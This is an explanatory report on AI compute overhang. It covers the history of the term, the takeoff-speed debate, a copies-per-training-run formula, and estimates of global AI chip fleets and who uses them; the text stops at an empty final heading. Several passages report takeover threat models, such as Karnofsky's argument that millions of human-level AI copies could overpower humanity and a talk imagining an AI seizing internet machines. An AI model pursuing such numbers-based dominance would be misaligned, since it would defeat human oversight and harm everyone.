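# Large AI inference fleets as a compute overhang

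## What an overhang is and why early investment was expected to prevent one

In AI, a compute overhang is a stock of computing power that exists before anyone has the software to make full use of it. Suppose a company then finishes a human-level model, one that can do essentially any cognitive task a person can do at a computer. If suitable chips are scarce, only a few copies can run at first, and the model's effects grow only as fast as factories can make more chips. But if millions of suitable chips are already running, the company may be able to start a great many copies almost at once.

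The actual world looks more like the second case. AI companies and cloud providers have bought millions of specialised chips, many of them to serve customers of today's models, before any model has matched people across all cognitive work. If a laboratory finished a human-level model tomorrow, how much work could the existing chips do with it that week? The answer is relevant to an older dispute about whether such AI will arrive gradually or abruptly.

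### Chips, tokens and operations

A language model is a mathematical function defined by numbers called parameters, or weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Training is the computation that finds good values for the weights. The developer feeds the model text and other data, measures its errors, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats the process on thousands of chips for weeks or months. The trained weights are stored in a file that the developer can copy to as many machines as it likes.

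Inference is the computation that runs a finished model. A customer sends a question, the chips run it through the model, and the model produces an answer one token at a time. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word.

Engineers measure both kinds of computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Producing a token takes roughly two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter the model uses on that token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, can do nearly 10^15 FLOP/s at a precision common in AI work, so one chip could produce at most about 5,000 tokens a second with this model. Real systems fall well short of that,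 often because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

Chips differ in processing power, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip with two and a half times the processing power of an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e. The inference fleet is the installed chips that companies use, or could use, to run models. How much human-level work a fleet could do depends on its size in H100e, how many tokens each chip produces, how many tokens match a person's working day, and whether the owners could free the chips from their current work.

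### How the word "overhang" changed its meaning

The idea is older than the chips. In the 1980s and 1990s several researchers, Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec among them, predicted human-level AI from the price of hardware. Once a processor that matched the human brain became cheap, they reasoned, the software would follow within a few decades. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined that argument and the possibility that the software would lag. ("Singularity" was then the usual word for a runaway growth of machine intelligence.)

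Sandberg argued in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that how abruptly human-level AI takes off depends on whether hardware or insight is the scarce input. If hardware is scarce, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as the biggest machine they can afford will run it. They then have little computing power left for more copies, and further growth has to wait for more hardware. If the missing input is an insight, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for it, past the point at which it could run a human-level mind. When somebody has the insight, there is already enough hardware for many copies, or for one copy that is much bigger or faster. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang. He concluded that people who expect human-level AI soon should expect a fairly gentle start, while people who expect it late should expect a sharp one.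 He found it hard to see how anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth start.

Sandberg leaned towards software as the scarce input. He estimated that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Some steps have to be done in sequence, so 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten. His evidence is weaker now, because language models later improved a great deal as developers used more compute to train them. The conditional part of his argument holds up better, since it covers what to expect whether hardware or software is scarce. His reasons for disliking the sharp version also still apply: societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems docile, and whoever moved first would gain enough to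 be tempted to cut corners on safety. He suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) as one possible remedy, though he doubted that anyone would want to.

In this early version, the surplus is a by-product of ordinary progress in computers, and nobody builds it for AI. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes a talk that describes the same kind of surplus. The speaker expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an internet full of other machines to take over. By contrast, companies bought today's fleets to run AI, and no AI would have to seize them because the owners would load the new model themselves.

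The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the term to more readers, in connection with how quickly a human-level machine would become superintelligent. An online reading group discussed the chapter on that question, and a comment in *Superintelligence 6* briefly gives both sides of the later dispute. The commenter understood another participant to be arguing that there should be no overhang of resources, because people would already have used them while AI was below human level. The commenter then suggested that there might still be an overhang if the ability to use the resources jumped, as it would if the weaker systems could not read.

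*Hardware overhang* (2018), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gave the definition that many people still cite. An overhang is a situation in which the hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when someone develops the software. If one powerful system existed, many probably would. If the software comes while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

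Five years later, the term had so many meanings that Zach Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, advised people to drop it or define it at every use. Stein-Perlman had seen researchers use several definitions, and friends gave still others. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which Stein-Perlman thought useless. The reason, given in the discussion under the post, is that a developer with arbitrarily good methods could train a human-level AI on very little hardware, so "enough" has no meaning until one specifies how good the methods are. If the field had to settle on one definition, Stein-Perlman suggested the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

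Stein-Perlman's definition concerns making a bigger model, whereas AI Impacts' concerned running many copies of a model that already exists. In the replies, one commenter listed seven things that people had used the word to express, including the chance that "a couple hackers in a garage" produce a breakthrough and the difference between the compute needed to build an advanced AI and the compute needed to run one.

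Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post distinguished between overhangs before and after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what this report calls a human-level model). A pre-AGI overhang exists to the degree that somebody could find an algorithm good enough for AGI before training runs reach the largest attainable size. This could be true because current methods would already suffice with less than a Manhattan Project's worth of effort, or because a few insights within reach would get the field to that point. The commenter first described the post-AGI overhang as a gap between the compute used to build the first AGI and the compute that more efficient designs would need. When someone asked exactly what the gap was between, the commenter replaced this with a gap in intelligence, meaning how much more capable a system could become with the same compute once AI had helped improve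 the algorithms.

The split helps keep dates straight, but it leaves out the simplest case, in which a company loads copies of an unchanged human-level model onto a million chips. This requires no surprise in training and no better algorithm. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, devrandom (2024) returned to the AI Impacts definition as the closest to the original use, and estimated that the training hardware alone could run millions of copies.

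Two of these quantities matter most for the present buildout. The *training overhang* is how much developers could quickly enlarge the largest training run with chips and money already available. The *fleet overhang* is how much human-level work the chips already installed could do as soon as a suitable model exists.

A company's training overhang and fleet overhang can be very different. Suppose a company owns a million H100e of chips, and its largest training run so far used 50,000 of them. It could use twenty times as many chips for its next run without buying any more, and this is its training overhang. If it does this and produces a human-level model, the training overhang is gone, unless the company can quickly raise money for more chips. But its fleet overhang is as large as the company can make it, because all million H100e are free to run the model as soon as training ends.

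### The case for early investment

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The best-known case for a slow takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked at OpenAI until early 2021. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* places Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* in a line of gradualist thought that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent growth a doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would bring the fastest growth in history. It is slow in the sense that large effects begin well before the most powerful systems arrive.

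Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) includes the essay's central passages. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a fast takeoff, answers them one by one before the two argue directly. Christiano reasons that people can usually build a worse version of something before the good one, so there will probably be a slightly worse AI before an incredibly intelligent one. The slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, so it would make money and investors would notice. He writes, "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily."

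He also makes the point in terms of cost. If somebody can raise a sum X to train an AI capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half of X and train one that would merely transform the world, because they would have earned enormous profits for half a year. The same reasoning applies to that earlier investor and to each one before, so at no point does a very profitable step remain untaken.

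In the 2021 discussion, Christiano estimated that research and development spending at the time was about $100 billion a year for hardware and $10 billion for AI, and he was betting on something more like trillions before the decisive period. He expected a massive expansion of semiconductor manufacturing, with the new capacity going into computers, as well as new computing clusters and wild bidding for inputs. He thought this spending should smooth progress because a neglected field is easier to improve than one that has already received heavy investment. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano thought such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers, and that nobody could make a similar jump past an industry that had already spent trillions on research. He said his view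 would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky and Christiano talked mostly about research budgets, and Christiano did not explicitly say that the chips would already be in data centers, but his argument extends easily to hardware. If weaker models earn money, then by the time a human-level model arrives, their owners will already have bought roughly as many chips as pay for themselves and will be training on as many as they can justify. The human-level model would then follow a long climb in spending. Early investment should therefore use up the training overhang, leaving no untouched money or hardware for a sudden rise.

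Christiano came close to this formulation in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 defence of his earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Critics held that the technique had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful. He replied in part that anyone who succeeds in slowing the growth of training runs should expect faster growth later, from a lower level of spending. He would much rather see the training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion. After a $1 billion run, a rich company can soon afford one ten times as large, but after a $10 billion run, a tenfold increase would bring the cost to $100 billion. He prefers the more expensive runs because he expects most safety research to be effective only once people can work with systems that are close to posing a risk.

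The argument mattered for policy because it implies that a pause is itself dangerous. Hadshar and Lintz wrote in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a moratorium on large training runs translates directly into a larger compute overhang. Not everyone who worried about overhangs accepted acceleration as the remedy. In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture responded to a related claim by Christiano, that developers should draw out the hidden abilities of existing models so that nobody gets a shock later. Conjecture argued that there is no clear line between using up that kind of overhang and discovering new capabilities, and that a little extra speed now could bring catastrophe much closer. This is a good reason to doubt that acceleration is worth the risk, but it does not settle whether heavy spending shrinks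 the training overhang.

### The fast-takeoff answer

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected mainly to the premises of Christiano's argument. He said that a precursor with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might not have 95 percent of the effect. Regulation might stop weaker AI from earning much, in which case trillions of dollars would not be invested. And the slightly worse system's results might not be enough to persuade a board to commit fully. Christiano was closer to right about spending specifically, since very heavy spending did come before human-level AI.

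A simpler answer to him is that even if companies do spend early, a better model can still use the chips they bought. The companion website to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a page on the subject, *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*. It reconstructs the case for racing as a hope that the smartest AIs would always need nearly all of the world's computing hardware to run, so that no single breakthrough could release thousands of them at once. But the bottleneck may be the compute needed to build an AI, with much less needed to run it. In that case, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware, which the developer can use to run many copies.

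If Anyone Builds It also describes a second route, in which the first such AI does take up a large share of the world's chips. That AI might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand AIs smarter than people, each thinking thousands of times faster. There is room for such efficiency gains, since a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city, while a human uses about as much as a large light bulb. The first route is much harder to dismiss because it requires only a finished model and chips that can run it, whereas the second requires the AI to do good research quickly.

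According to the same page, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, used the overhang argument in 2023 as a reason to move fast, then set about building far more computing hardware. Yudkowsky and Soares take this as proof that the reason was hollow. The argument and the building are at least awkward together. They are compatible in the training sense of overhang, since a company that trains on all the hardware it buys leaves little room for a sudden increase in training compute. But they are in tension in the fleet sense, because every additional chip could help run the human-level model when it comes.

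Christiano's side can also reply that the chips in a working fleet are running earlier models. The economy already benefits from that work, so the sudden change is only the difference between what the old model did on those chips and what the new one does. If the old model was nearly as good, as Christiano expects, that difference is modest even on millions of chips. Yudkowsky instead expects thresholds like the one in a nuclear pile, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 lead to very different output. If he is right, a larger fleet makes the jump larger.

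## Why training one model leaves enough chips to run many copies

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer works only if a human-level model would take much less computing power to run than to train. Today's language models meet that condition by a wide margin, and a few numbers are enough to estimate how many copies could run on the chips that trained one.

### The copies formula

Let P be the number of parameters that a model uses on each token, and D the number of tokens it processes in training. If the developer trains on a text twice, its tokens count twice. For each token, the chips first run the model forwards to predict it, which takes the usual 2P operations. They then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about 4P more. Training therefore takes about 6PD operations.

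If training lasts T seconds, the chips carry out 6PD/T operations per second. A copy that writes r tokens per second needs 2Pr. If the chips work equally well in both jobs, the number of copies they can run is

N = (6PD / T) ÷ (2Pr) = 3D / (T × r)

The chips process D/T tokens per second in training. So chips that can train a model on a million tokens per second can generate three million tokens per second with it.

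The number of parameters, P, cancels out. A model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much compute to run, but the developer also needed ten times as many chips to train it on the same text in the same time. Size alone therefore does not reduce the number of copies. With a fixed set of chips, a larger model would mean fewer copies, because it would take longer to train and T would go up.

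In practice, developers train larger models on more text. The Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study of how best to use a given amount of training compute, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20P, training takes 120P² operations and N becomes 60P/(T × r). A hundred times more training compute is then enough for ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the run takes as long as before, the chips used for training can run ten times as many copies.

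### GPT-4 as a worked case

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run something like 300,000 copies in parallel, each producing ten words per second. The formula gives the same number with D = 10 trillion tokens, T = 115 days (about 10 million seconds) and r = 10 tokens per second. At those values, the chips processed about a million tokens per second in training, so they could generate about three million per second. Ten words are closer to 13 tokens, which would lower the figure to about 230,000.

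OpenAI never published the formula's inputs for GPT-4. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days, and unconfirmed accounts put the training text at about 13 trillion tokens. Those figures yield 450,000 to 500,000 copies. The formula counts only the chips used for training, but a company can run a model on any suitable chips it has. Lee estimates that by December 2025 Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data center could have done about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the time the original took. It could therefore have run about 70 times as many copies, or 21 million using Davidson's figure.

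A "copy" in these calculations is one stream of text, and many streams can share a single set of weights. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs and progress, notes that companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips but need only a few dozen for each running instance. The training chips therefore have room for roughly a thousand instances, and each would have to generate several hundred streams at once to make 300,000 copies. Inference systems routinely do this, because a chip that has fetched a weight from memory can apply it to many conversations before fetching the next one. Training also takes more memory than running, so the chips used to train a model have enough memory to hold its weights. Liu estimates in *Fermi Estimation for Neural Networks* that a trillion-parameter model would need the memory of 50 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to run and 200 to train.

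### Where the formula breaks

The most doubtful assumption is that chips are as efficient in inference as in training. In training, many tokens pass through the model together, so the chip does a lot of arithmetic for each weight it fetches. In inference, the chip must fetch the weights again for every new token, and its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time unless many conversations share each pass. If chips reached 40 percent of their peak speed in training but only 10 percent in inference, the estimate of 300,000 copies of GPT-4 would fall to 75,000.

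The formula also leaves out the tokens a model reads. Reading a 2,000-token document takes about as many operations as writing 2,000 tokens, although the chips can process the document in one efficient pass. An AI doing office work might read far more than it writes, so the value of r has to account for reading.

Other changes increase the number of copies. Developers now often depart from the Chinchilla rule by training a smaller model on more text, because a small model costs less to serve for as long as customers use it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, that much text would suit a model with 750 billion parameters, but the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. Halving P and doubling D leaves the training compute, 6PD, unchanged and doubles the number of copies.

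Reinforcement learning changes the formula itself. In this kind of training, the model writes attempts at a problem, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, at 2P operations per token. If the model writes G tokens this way and learns from D tokens in all, training costs 6PD + 2PG operations, and

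N = (3D + G) / (T × r)

In the extreme case where nearly all the compute goes into generating attempts, the factor of three disappears, and the chips can generate only as many tokens per second as they did during training. But the loss of efficiency mostly disappears too, since the developer has already had to make the chips good at inference. Vladimir Nesov points out in a forum post that slow generation on older hardware forces developers to process attempts in larger batches. This is a reason to do reinforcement learning on the best inference chips, which would then be well suited to serving the finished model.

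These corrections could plausibly move the GPT-4 figure by a factor of ten in either direction. The published estimates for human-level AI are much further apart than that.

### Estimates from millions to trillions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, to argue that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower humanity through their numbers. His figures came from Bio Anchors, a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the compute needed for human-level AI partly from comparisons with the human brain. Karnofsky assumed that the first such system would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 operations to train and need 10^14 operations per second to run. Dividing the training operations by the operations needed per second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. With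 as much compute as it had used for training, the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. He compared this to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population, and thought it only a starting point because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

Karnofsky assumed that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate. He also assumed a training run ten times larger than the report's central estimate of what would be available by 2036. Both assumptions raise the number of copies. He says the number would be higher still under the report's central assumptions, in which human-level AI comes later.

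Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, built an economic model of takeoff on the same foundations. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, human-level AI would take 10^36 operations to train and 10^16 operations per second to run. Combined with some other assumptions, this implied that by the time anyone trained a human-level AI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion of them.

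Davidson expected developers to start using this spare compute before then. They could let a weaker model think for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best, and so get the output of perhaps a billion human-level AIs well before a training run of 10^36 operations. He thought this could make the training run needed for full automation 10 to 1,000 times smaller, possibly more. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he described the developers as "swimming in runtime compute". If human-level AI had not arrived by about 2035, they would have enough compute to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best models of the day. But if developers use the surplus to get human-level work out of a weaker model, each human-equivalent worker takes more compute, so the first human-level system arrives with fewer copies than the simple ratio suggests.

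Both of these estimates start from training compute. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, also counted the chips that serve customers. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he expected training clusters equal to more than 10 million A100 chips by 2027, with inference fleets "much larger still". He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens per minute and that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly the same. He estimated that the fleets could then run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, producing about 14 trillion tokens a day, which he likened to the text of the whole internet. The owner could also run fewer copies at higher speed, for example a million at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner said the exact numbers mattered little and that he meant only to show the idea was plausible.

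In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated a definition of "powerful AI" that he had first published in 2024. Under this definition, the resources used to train the model can run millions of instances of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He said this matched the cluster size he expected by about 2027. Amodei also asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. Fortune (2026) mentioned this imagined country alongside the millions of instances, but Amodei does not calculate the 50 million from a number of chips.

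| Estimate | Compute counted | What one copy is | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson on GPT-4 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | A stream of 10 words per second | About 300,000 |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 operations, used over a year | A human-level AI at 10^14 operations per second | Several hundred million |
| Davidson | Based on a run of 10^36 operations | A human-level AI at 10^16 operations per second | About 10 trillion |
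| Aschenbrenner | Projected fleets of 2027 | A researcher thinking at 100 tokens per minute | About 100 million |
| Amodei | Projected training chips of about 2027 | An instance at 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because they define a copy differently. At Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens per minute per copy, GPT-4's training chips, generating three million tokens per second, could run 1.8 million copies instead of 300,000. If each of Amodei's millions of instances ran 10 to 100 times faster than a person, together they would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people. Aschenbrenner expected about the same amount of work from a larger stock of chips.

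The gap between Karnofsky and Davidson has a different cause. Davidson's training run uses a million times more compute than Karnofsky's, but his AI needs only a hundred times more compute to run, so the ratio of training compute to running compute is 10,000 times higher. Karnofsky also spreads the compute over a year, whereas Davidson's total corresponds to a training run of about four months, which adds another factor of three. Together, these differences raise the number of copies from 300 million to 10 trillion.

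Training compute can rise this much faster than running compute because of what Bio Anchors calls the horizon length, which is how long the model has to think before the developer can tell whether it did well. If the model can learn from tasks that take seconds, training takes comparatively little compute. If it has to learn from tasks that take months, each lesson uses far more compute, but the finished model needs no more per second to run. People who think that human-level AI will be very hard to train should therefore expect more copies of it when it comes, unless they think it will be just as hard to run. Conversely, Davidson notes that if training took less than 10^28 operations, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. Using his figure for the compute each copy needs, the chips for a four-month training run of that size could run about 100,000 copies.

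The brain comparisons behind these figures are very uncertain, but the copies formula gives a similar result without them. If a developer used Karnofsky's 10^30 operations over four months according to the Chinchilla rule, the model would train on about 1.8 quadrillion tokens. The same chips could then write about 550 million tokens per second, enough for about 330 million copies at 100 tokens per minute. Karnofsky's own figure for the compute needed to run one copy would allow about a billion copies on those chips, only three times as many. The formula has its own weakness here, because 1.8 quadrillion tokens is far more text than people have written, and most of it would have to come from the model's own attempts at problems.

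### Whether the compute would be available

A reader of Karnofsky's post on a discussion forum asked where the compute for the copies would come from, since a developer that rented its chips and spent 99 percent of its budget on training could afford only about a hundredth as much compute for running the model. The reply was that the first such model might use up everything its developer had, but that investors who had paid for a speculative project would surely pay as much again once it had worked, and that falling prices would soon let somebody else afford both training and running a model. Even without new money, the remaining 1 percent of the budget would run about three million copies for a year on Karnofsky's figures. The problem is smaller for a company that owns its chips, since it still has them when training ends.

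Another critic doubted that the training run would be as large as 10^30 operations, which is tens of thousands of times what GPT-4 probably took. At 2021 prices, such a run would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output, whereas Bio Anchors itself assumed that developers would be willing to spend about $100 billion on one run by 2040. The critic noted that prices had been halving every two and a half to four years. At that rate, the run would still cost roughly $150 billion to $750 billion in 2036. The critic also thought that Karnofsky had not given enough support for hundreds of millions of copies, but that his conclusion could stand without them. This seems right, as a few million expert workers who never sleep would already be a great many.

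A more practical objection is that a company will want its training chips back. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* asks where the next model would train if its predecessor's copies had taken over the training chips. The magazine considers it more reasonable to assume that AI companies use about 60 percent of their compute to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments, though it calls these numbers extremely rough guesses. The objection is strong against estimates that count only the training chips, but much weaker against the idea of a fleet overhang. On the same guesses, the chips that serve customers could run twice as many copies as the training chips could, and the next training run could still go ahead. Customers would have to switch to the new model or give up some of their capacity.

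### Increasing returns from training once

A company trains a model once and can then copy it at almost no cost, so it can get more than twice the output from twice the chips. Epoch AI calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property. With twice the chips, the company can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so that each copy does more. An employer who doubles their staff gets only the first gain, because each new person has to learn the job separately.

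Epoch AI expresses this as a formula with two assumptions. The first is that doubling inference compute doubles the output of the same model. The second is that a developer can trade one kind of compute for the other. If training compute falls by a factor of x, the developer can keep output the same by raising inference compute by a factor of x^c, where c is a constant. Developers can already trade in both directions. They can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes more training compute and less inference compute, or have a model reason in steps and try several times, which does the opposite.

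Now shrink the training compute from A all the way down to one unit. To keep output the same, inference compute has to grow from B to B × A^c. Since output is proportional to inference compute when training is fixed, it must be proportional to

B × A^c

Based on earlier work, Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a company uses 10^26 operations for training and the same for inference. Doubling either one doubles output, so doubling both gives four times the output for twice the total compute. If c were 0.5, doubling both would give about 2.8 times the output.

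The trade between training and inference compute usually works over only a few orders of magnitude, but that is enough for increasing returns as long as the two grow together. These returns must eventually stop increasing, because no amount of training will let a model produce an original token with less than about one operation. Epoch AI also assumes constant prices, though a large increase in AI work would lower its price. Doubling the number of copies doubles their output only if there is enough separate work for them, which is more plausible for answering customers' questions than for a single research project.

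Within those limits, the same formula describes how a better model affects an installed fleet. B stays the same and A goes up. With c = 1, a model trained on ten times the compute would make the existing chips ten times as productive as soon as their owner loaded it. The formula also bears on the forum reader's question, because a company with a fixed amount of compute would maximize its output by giving a share of c/(1 + c) to training. When c is 1, that share is half, so the company would have as much compute for running its models as it had used to train them, without raising more money.

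## How large the deployed fleets are and who controls them

The size of the fleet overhang depends on how many chips are installed worldwide and how many of them the developer of a human-level model could use, including chips that weren't used to train it.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but some of those chips were not yet running. About 16 million H100e were in operation if chips usually start work one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. A short delay makes such a difference because the stock tripled during 2025. On these numbers, buyers acquired a fifth of the total in the last three months of the year.

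Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold per year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had grown about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun to ship its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of it by the end of July.

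Epoch AI has not published a world total for late 2026, but the sales trend allows a rough estimate. If quarterly sales grew 2.5-fold from about 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, they would reach about 10 million by the end of 2026. The total sold would then be close to 50 million H100e, with about 40 million running if chips enter use one quarter after sale. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

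### How reliable the count is

Chip makers do not consistently publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, which supplies over 60 percent of the total, it splits the company's reported revenue among chip types, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides by estimated prices. The estimates for Amazon's Trainium chips are the least certain because the evidence is mostly indirect. Most of the 90 percent ranges extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The count omits some smaller manufacturers and includes retired chips, but neither is likely to change the total much.

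Converting chips into H100e adds another approximation. Epoch AI compares the chips' peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, where the H100 can do 1,979 trillion operations per second. This is about twice the 10^15 FLOP/s given earlier, because chips work roughly twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Using 8-bit rather than 16-bit speeds usually makes little difference to the ratio between two chips. Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e and Nvidia's GB200 as about 2.5, while the older A100 counts as roughly a third. These ratios are based on theoretical peak speeds, and real performance can differ.

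There is limited evidence on how long chips sit idle before they are first used. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a chip reaches a server manufacturer, well before it reaches a data center. Overheating racks also delayed many GB200 installations for months in early 2025. Some critics of the AI boom, including Zitron (2026) in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, doubt that the missing chips are a minor matter.

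Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) argues that customers who cannot install their chips will eventually stop buying more, so strong sales suggest there was no severe bottleneck in the recent past. This is a good argument against a backlog of uninstalled chips lasting years. A backlog of several months is still possible, and when sales grow this fast, several months of purchases are a large part of the total stock.

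### Why the capacity to run agents grew faster than compute

Even a perfect count of H100e would miss part of the growth in the world's capacity to run agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, this capacity grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6×.

The two differ because H100e measures only arithmetic, while memory often limits how fast a chip can generate text. A large model also has to be spread across many chips, which must exchange partial results for every token. The index introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore includes memory and the connections between chips.

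Both matter a lot for agents, because agents work with long inputs. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* models an ordinary request as 8,000 tokens read and 1,000 written, and agent requests as 25,000 or 128,000 tokens read for the same output. A model keeps intermediate results for all the text it has read, and the chips must fetch them again for each new token. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips can work in racks of 72, with fast connections that let them share a large model and its long inputs. By the end of 2025, these two chips provided about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power.

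Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 suggests that the average H100e in the stock could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the first human-level model works like today's agents, counting H100e alone will understate how quickly the fleet overhang is growing.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had the most, with about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly three quarters of which came from its own TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there.

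The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge fleets but use large parts of them to run advertising and recommendations or, in Google's case, to serve cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each leading developer was using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined. SpaceXAI in the table is the former xAI, which SpaceX acquired.

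| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) | 90% range | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
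| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly SpaceX's Colossus data centers |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together used about 3.5 million H100e, which is 20 to 30 percent of the world's running compute, depending on how long chips take to install. All five developers used about 6.1 million, or 38 percent if 16 million H100e were running. The rest of the compute probably went to smaller language-model developers, people running freely downloadable models, recommendation systems, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

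The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using Nvidia's mix of sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, very close to the main estimate. The Anthropic figure is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor is not an ideal source, but Anthropic uses a single Amazon campus in Indiana with about 470,000 H100e, which makes a total above a million plausible. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta depend heavily on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips. For example, DeepMind's share of Google's fleet could be from a third to two thirds.

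### How the developers divide their compute

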